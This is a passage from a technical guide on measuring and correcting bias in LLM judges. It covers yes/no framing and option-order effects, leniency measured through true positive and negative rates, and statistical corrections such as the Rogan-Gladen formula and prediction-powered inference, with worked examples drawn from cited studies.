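If the answer options distort the verdict, a team can drop them. Huang also had models state in their own words what they would do. A second model then recorded which course of action the first had chosen, or that it had made no clear choice. Two models from different families were used for this recording. Each found a clear choice in 97.5% of the 23,035 responses, and they never recorded opposite choices for the same response. The results correlated well (0.87) with ratings the original models had given on numerical scales.

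The transcribers were less reliable at recognising when a response made no choice. All 159 of their disagreements were about this. Huang checked 120 mostly difficult cases by hand, and his labels on this question matched one transcriber's 88% of the time and the other's 78%.

Elkins and Chun found a more serious version of the problem. They had people sort responses into five categories, including "uncertain" and "refused", and then gave GPT-4o-mini the same task. It was nearly as good as the human coders at telling support from opposition, but neither it nor GPT-5-mini ever used the categories for abstaining. In 13% of the responses, the reasoning contradicted the stated decision, perhaps because the models had to give the decision first.

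A judge's grades are probably harder to transcribe than responses to Huang's dilemmas, which offered only two courses of action. About "Canberra, in 1901", a judge might write, "The city is right, but parliament didn't meet there until 1927." The transcriber would have to decide whether this amounts to "accurate", and any leniency or bias in that decision would affect the result. The team can avoid some of this by having the judge say whether the answer contains a factual error, because the judge's text then answers that question directly.

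If the judge replies in free text, the answer words and their order can't influence its reply, but a lenient judge does not become stricter. Using free text also doubles the number of calls. Until someone tests it on grading, it seems more useful as an occasional check on a yes/no judge than as a replacement.

### A test a team can run

The following test needs about 300 outputs of the kind the judge will grade. At least a third should be borderline, because the bias is harder to see in clear cases. Each output goes to the judge seven times, in separate calls.

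| Question | Order of the options | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer accurate? | Yes, no | Baseline |
| Is this answer accurate? | Yes, no | Measures randomness |
| Is this answer factually correct? | Yes, no | Measures ordinary sensitivity to wording |
| Is this answer inaccurate? | Yes, no | Opposite of the baseline |
| Is this answer accurate? | No, yes | Reverses the order |
| Is this answer inaccurate? | No, yes | Reverses the order and the question |
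| Is this answer accurate or inaccurate? | Each order for half of the outputs | Compares yes/no with a named choice |

Before running the test, the team should answer ten items by hand in every version and check that the software converts each "yes" and "no" to the right verdict. This check would have caught the mistake in the first version of JudgeSense. The team should also count refusals and unreadable answers separately, because treating them as "no" would make the judge falsely appear to lean toward "no". In JudgeSense, one judge declined to answer about a quarter of a set of medical items that most of the other judges answered.

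Suppose the 300 outputs give these results.

| Comparison | Changed or contradictory | Double yeses | Double noes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt again | 3 (1%) | – | – |
| Reworded in the same direction | 12 (4%) | – | – |
| Opposite question, "yes" first | 36 (12%) | 33 | 3 |
| Opposite question, "no" first | 36 (12%) | 21 | 15 |

The judge is stable, changing only 1% of its verdicts when asked the same question again. Reversing the question changes three times as many verdicts as rewording it. With "yes" first, the lean toward "yes" is (33 − 3)/600, or +5 points, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. With "no" first, it is (21 − 15)/600, or +1 point. The bias toward "yes" itself is the average of the two, +3 points, and the bias toward the first option is half the difference, +2 points. Inconsistency is 12% in both orders, so measuring it alone would miss the effect of order.

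This team could remove the position effect by alternating the order of the options. For the remaining 3 points, it could report the results of both wordings and their average, or switch to the named choice if human labels show that to be more accurate. If the judge had been just as inconsistent but hadn't leaned either way, people should review the outputs on which it contradicted itself. If the plain repeat had changed 10% or more of the verdicts, the team would first have to make the judge more stable, for example by lowering the temperature or taking the majority verdict of several runs.

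The test should use the same reasoning setting, answer labels and software as the real evaluation. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty, instead of calling the model directly, its agreement with itself on coherence ratings fell from 99.8% to 68.4%.

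## Measuring and correcting a judge's false approvals

A judge can answer opposite questions consistently and still be wrong about the same outputs every time. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six LLM judges whether chatbot responses were safe, and repeated the test in six languages. On 300 responses about subjects such as finance, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in every language, but so would a judge that calls everything safe. The paper gives no chance-corrected agreement score for GPT-4o-mini, and such a score is undefined when a judge gives every response the same verdict, so GPT-4o-mini may have called all 300 safe.

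A judge's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) show how often it wrongly rejects good outputs and wrongly approves bad ones, but calculating them requires human verdicts on some of the outputs.

### Why overall accuracy hides leniency

Jain and colleagues tested 14 judges on feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts checked nearly 6,000 pieces of this feedback, from six of the models, and found about 7.5% invalid because it was wrong or referred to code that didn't exist. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

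With rates of exactly 96% and 25%, a judge would be right about

0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25 = 90.7%

of the feedback. A judge that approved everything without reading it would be right about 92.5%. When bad outputs are this rare, overall accuracy mostly measures how readily a judge approves.

Accuracy can even favour the worse judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, but approved only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share. Its accuracy on this mix would be 81.5%, well below 90.7%. Yet it approved valid feedback 37 points more often than invalid feedback, and the 96%/25% judge only 21 points more often. Statisticians call this difference Youden's J:

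J = TPR − (1 − TNR) = TPR + TNR − 1.

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by J, or by the average of the two rates, which ranks judges in the same order. In their simulations, 75% of the time this average picked the judge that was best at ranking models, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for the F1 score.

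A lenient judge is also a poor filter. Suppose the judge that approves 96% of good outputs and rejects 25% of bad ones grades 1,000 outputs, 75 of them bad. It rejects about 19 bad outputs and 37 good ones, so two out of three rejections are mistakes, and the share of bad outputs falls only from 7.5% to 6.0%. Even much better judges raise many false alarms when failures are rare. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested judges on clinical errors that the researchers had inserted. It estimates that 63% of the strongest judge's warnings would be right if 5% of cases contained an error, but only 25% if 1% did.

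### Lenient judges and strict judges

An earlier model of leniency comes from Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*. In this model, a judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c. Otherwise it says "correct" with probability P₊, whatever the answer is. This means that

TPR = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P₊,

TNR = P_c + (1 − P_c) × (1 − P₊).

Adding the two lines and subtracting 1 leaves P_c, so P_c equals J. P₊ measures which way the judge leans when it isn't tracking the truth. For the 96%/25% judge, P_c is 0.21 and P₊ is about 0.95.

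Thakur and colleagues had judges compare answers to 400 trivia questions with reference answers and reply "correct" or "incorrect". P₊ was above 0.5 for seven of the eight judges with listed estimates, and 0.99 for Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 70B also accepted many answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure".

Other judges reject too much. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct program and one buggy one. The models answered "Does the code meet the requirement?" without running the code. Depending on the model, the prompt and the set of tasks, they wrongly rejected between 22.5% and 92% of the correct programs. Nearly half of the reasons the models gave were supposed errors in the program's logic, and another 14% were requirements that the task didn't contain.

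The next table compares the two rates across studies. The trivia figures follow from the estimates of P_c and P₊, and the program figures are for HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks.

| Judge | Task | TPR (%) | TNR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 14 judges (Jain and colleagues) | Feedback on student programs | Above 96 | Below 25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Thakur and colleagues) | Trivia answers | 96 | 91 |
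| Llama 2 70B (Thakur and colleagues) | Trivia answers | Almost 100 | 66 |
| GPT-4o, verdict only (Jin and Chen) | Programs | 74 | 98 |
| GPT-4o, also asked to explain and fix | Programs | 27 | 100 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, verdict only (Jin and Chen) | Programs | 74 | 98 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, also asked to explain and fix | Programs | 64 | 99 |

GPT-4o was a judge in both the first and last of these studies. It caught 98% of the buggy programs in the last study, but no judge in the first caught more than 54% of the invalid feedback. A judge's leniency therefore depends on the task and the prompt as well as the model.

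Several differences could explain the contrast. The buggy programs contained known bugs, while the invalid feedback contained language models' own mistakes, which may be harder for another model to spot. The prompts also differed. Jain and colleagues described the feedback as the work of a teaching assistant, and the example verdict in their prompt was "valid". In an experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, mostly favourable examples made another judge much more lenient. Jin and Chen told the model that it was a senior engineer specialising in code review. Their longest prompt asked for an explanation and a fix if the answer was "no", which may have biased the model towards finding a fault. But asking only for an explanation didn't always make judges stricter. Mistral Small's false rejections on HumanEval fell from 36% to 31% when the prompt asked for one.

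None of these studies shows that the question format caused the errors. Jin and Chen varied what the prompt requested besides the verdict, and Thakur and colleagues varied how much guidance it gave, but neither study reversed the question or replaced it with a choice between two named verdicts. The question "Does the code meet the requirement?" produced too many rejections, the opposite of what we would expect if a pull towards "yes" were the main problem.

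Leniency does appear in other recent work. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best small judges were approvals of wrong answers. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three of the four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. These figures depend on how many good and bad outputs the test contains, so they aren't enough to determine a judge's false-approval and false-rejection rates.

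Sometimes it isn't clear which judge is wrong. In the safety study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most responses about regulated subjects as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges mostly accepted them. The six judges' verdicts on the English responses about these subjects matched 74% of the time, which was no better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.04). For violence and similar subjects, they matched 92% of the time, with an alpha of 0.60. The study had no human verdicts to show whether Haiku was too strict or the others too lenient. A team has to decide what counts as safe before it can measure how often a judge wrongly approves or rejects a response.

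### What leniency does to an approval rate

If a share g of the outputs is good, the measured approval rate P is the sum of the judge's right and wrong approvals:

P = g × TPR + (1 − g)(1 − TNR).

Consider two models graded by the 96%/25% judge. The first gives good outputs 92.5% of the time and the second 60% of the time.

First model: 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.75 = 94.4%

Second model: 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 87.6%

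The second model looks almost as good as the first, because the judge has shrunk a gap of 32.5 points to about 7. Rearranging the formula shows why:

P = J × g + (1 − TNR).

Any difference in g is multiplied by J, which is 0.21 here. The two models stay in the same order as long as J is positive and the judge has the same error rates for both.

In Thakur and colleagues' model, the judge's approval rate P is a weighted average of the true rate g and P₊, with a weight of J on g. The 96%/25% judge gives g a weight of only 21% and pulls every approval rate towards its P₊ of 95%. It therefore overrates any model whose answers are good less than 95% of the time and slightly underrates any better model. A strict judge pulls rates down instead. When GPT-4o gave only a verdict on programs, its rates were 74% and 98%. A judge with those rates would underrate any model that was right more than about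 8% of the time.

### Undoing the distortion

A team that knows both error rates can solve the formula for g:

g = (P + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

For the second model, this gives (0.876 + 0.25 − 1)/0.21, or 60%. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Dividing by J also magnifies chance variation. With 1,000 outputs, the measured 87.6% has a margin of error of 2.0 points. Dividing by 0.21 makes the margin almost five times as large, so the corrected figure is 60% plus or minus 9.7 points, even if the team knows the judge's error rates exactly.

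This magnification complicates the advice to choose judges by J. In one comparison by Collot and colleagues, where 8.3% of responses broke a rule, judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other responses. Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49), but B has the higher accuracy (90% against 85%). A also flags more responses, so its measured violation rate varies more by chance. If P is the share of responses a judge flags, the standard deviation of a single verdict, √(P(1 − P)), divided by J is about 0.65 for both judges, so they would be about equally good at detecting a small difference between two models that break the rule about this often.

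In practice, the team has to estimate TPR and TNR from outputs that people have also graded, which adds more uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes it. Apart from small adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is

[P(1 − P)/n + (1 − g)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + g² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²,

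where n is the number of outputs that only the judge has graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the human-graded set. In simulations with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, this interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, as it should. The usual interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

The human-graded set needs enough bad outputs to estimate the TNR well. A random sample of 200 outputs from a model that is right 92.5% of the time contains only about 15 bad ones, which is too few. In the example, the margin of error would be about 44 points, compared with 22 if the team had graded 100 good and 100 bad outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest grading a small pilot set first and using the results to decide how many good and bad outputs to collect.

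The correction can give impossible results when the judge's true negative rate (TNR) is estimated from very few bad outputs. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the TNR for one dataset was based on three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. A corrected rate is negative whenever the measured rate is lower than the judge's estimated rate of false approvals, 1 − TNR.

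The extra bad outputs should resemble those the judge will normally grade. Choosing outputs that the judge has already rejected would make the TNR look too high, because the set would exclude the bad outputs the judge approves. Choosing only difficult cases could make the TNR look too low.

### Whether the human labels are better used directly

More simply, the team could use its 200 human labels on random outputs from the new model and report the share that people approve. If the true share is 60%, the margin of error is 6.8 points.

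Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from this human estimate and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = human approval in the sample + λ × (judge's approval of all outputs − judge's approval in the sample).

The weight λ is larger for a better judge. If people approve 60% of the sample and the judge approves 89% of it but 87.6% of all outputs, the sample was probably slightly better than average, so the method lowers the estimate a little. The table gives approximate margins of error for the second model, with 200 human labels and 1,000 outputs graded by the 96%/25% judge.

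| Method | Whose outputs people grade | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | The new model's | 6.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | The new model's | 6.5 |
| Inverted formula, 100 good and 100 bad outputs | Older models' | 22 |
| Inverted formula, 185 good and 15 bad outputs | Older models' | 44 |

Such a lenient judge adds almost no information to the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that prediction-powered inference outperformed the inverted formula, with the largest advantage when the judge was poor.

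Better judges can make the inverted formula worthwhile. Lee and colleagues compare it with using the same number of human labels directly, assuming that the judge can grade an unlimited number of outputs. If a judge's TPR and TNR are equal, the formula can be more precise only when both exceed about 85%. With both at 90%, it is more precise when the true share of good outputs is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task for the judge.

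The inverted formula can also reuse labels from older models, even if those models were much better or worse than the new one, whereas prediction-powered inference needs labels that represent the new model's outputs. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compares the inverted formula with a third method, which converts a judge's numerical scores into estimates of human approval. This method needed fewer labels than the inverted formula. But when the share of good outputs in the labelled data differed from the share in the test data, its estimates were off by up to 14 points, while the inverted formula's were off by less than 1.

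### Combining several judges

Taking a majority vote among several judges doesn't help much if most of them are lenient. For the programming feedback, a majority vote of the 14 judges rejected only 19% of the invalid items. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four judges do. This raised the TNR to 31%, with a TPR of 95.5%.

The gain is small because the judges tend to miss the same errors. If 14 judges each rejected 25% of the invalid items independently, at least four would reject a given invalid item 48% of the time, and all 14 would miss it only 2% of the time. In fact, more than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges.

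The veto looks much better as a way to estimate approval rates. Across the six models with human labels, its largest error was 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote and 17.6 for the worst single judge. The researchers calculated the figures for the two votes after repairing many missing or badly formatted verdicts. Before the repair, the majority vote was off by up to 14.8 points, partly because it treated a missing verdict as a rejection. The veto was less sensitive to missing verdicts because it counted only explicit rejections.

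But the small error depends on how good the six models were. All of them gave valid feedback between 86.5% and 95.4% of the time, and in that range the false rejections roughly cancel the false approvals. With the same TPR and TNR, the veto would give a model that was right 60% of the time an approval rate of

0.6 × 0.955 + 0.4 × 0.69 = 84.9%,

which is 25 points too high. The team also needs human labels to choose the number of votes for a veto, and Jain and colleagues chose four using the models on which they report the error.

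Their second method corrects for the judges' error rates directly. Each of the 14 judges graded feedback from 14 models, which gives 196 approval rates. The researchers assumed that the formula for P holds for every pair of judge and model, which leaves 42 unknowns: the share of valid feedback for each model, and a TPR and a TNR for each judge. A regression then fits these unknowns to the 196 approval rates while keeping them close to the human labels, with most weight on the TNRs.

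The method needs human labels because a 94.4% approval rate could come from a lenient judge grading a model that is right 92.5% of the time, or from a perfect judge grading one that is right 94.4% of the time. Without labels, its largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one model, it matched the best vote, and with labels for five, its average error on the sixth fell to 1.2 points. Labelling the feedback of five models took about 200 hours.

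An error of 1.2 points is less impressive than it sounds, because the six models were similar. Guessing, without a judge, that each model was as good as the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points on average. A better test would include some much weaker models, where the regression should have a bigger advantage over guessing if the judges' error rates stay the same.

### When error rates differ between the models

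Both the regression and the inverted formula with reused labels assume that a judge makes errors at the same rate for every model. Even a small difference can matter. Suppose the 96%/25% judge has a TNR of only 20% for the second model, perhaps because its mistakes are more persuasive. The judge now approves 89.6% of its outputs, and the correction with the old TNR gives

(0.896 + 0.25 − 1)/0.21 = 69.5%

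instead of 60%. In general, if the true rates for the new model exceed the assumed ones by ΔTPR and ΔTNR, the corrected figure is off by

[g × ΔTPR − (1 − g) × ΔTNR] / J,

so a judge with a low J magnifies this error just as it magnifies chance variation.

A judge's false approval rate can differ between models because they make different kinds of mistakes. In Thakur and colleagues' trivia test, GPT-4 Turbo, acting as the judge, rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague. If one model usually gives wrong names and another usually gives vague answers, the judge will approve a far larger share of the second model's incorrect answers.

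*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which the correction made a wrong conclusion worse. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions. Mistral Large judged whether their reasoning, with the final answer removed, was accurate and sufficient to reach the right answer. It approved 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's, possibly because Gemma's reasoning left more out. Its TNRs were closer, at 40% and 35%. The table gives the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen.

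| Method | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | – |
| Uncorrected approval rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

If the formula uses the same error rates for both models, the estimated difference between them is the difference in their approval rates divided by J. The correction therefore nearly tripled a lead that already favored the wrong model. Using separate error rates avoided a confidently wrong answer, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference favored the right model but overstated its lead.

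Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its confidence interval. A large difference is a clear warning against using the same error rates for both models, but a small one doesn't guarantee that doing so is safe. On maths questions, for example, the two models were almost equally accurate and the interval for the difference in J included zero. Correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

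The same problem arises when a team compares prompts for one model. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied how often models made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists after different follow-up messages. An automatic scorer that combined fixed rules with an LLM judge had a high overall F1 score of 0.916. But it wrongly flagged between 3% and 33% of acceptable responses, depending on the type of follow-up message. The samples were small, and these differences could have been due to chance.

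A larger comparison on matched cases gives better evidence. A message expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims over a neutral message by 9.3 points when measured with the scorer, but by only 2.3 points when measured with a separate LLM rater, which Crayton used as the reference. For another message, Crayton tried to correct the scorer's result using error rates from 48 labelled responses per type of message. The corrected increase was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

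Researchers sometimes lack labels for one of the groups they compare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper raise similar points. The judge had a TPR of 87% and a TNR of 97%, but the labelled set contained no pairs of human reviewers. Applying the same rates to those pairs requires an assumption that the paper describes as plausible but untested.

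A team that compares two models should therefore have people grade a random sample of outputs from each. If it can't, it should at least check how much its result depends on the assumed error rates. If a judge approves 87.6% of outputs and has a TPR of 96%, a TNR of 25% implies that 60% of the outputs are good. A TNR of 20% would imply 47.5%, and a TNR of 30% would imply 68%.
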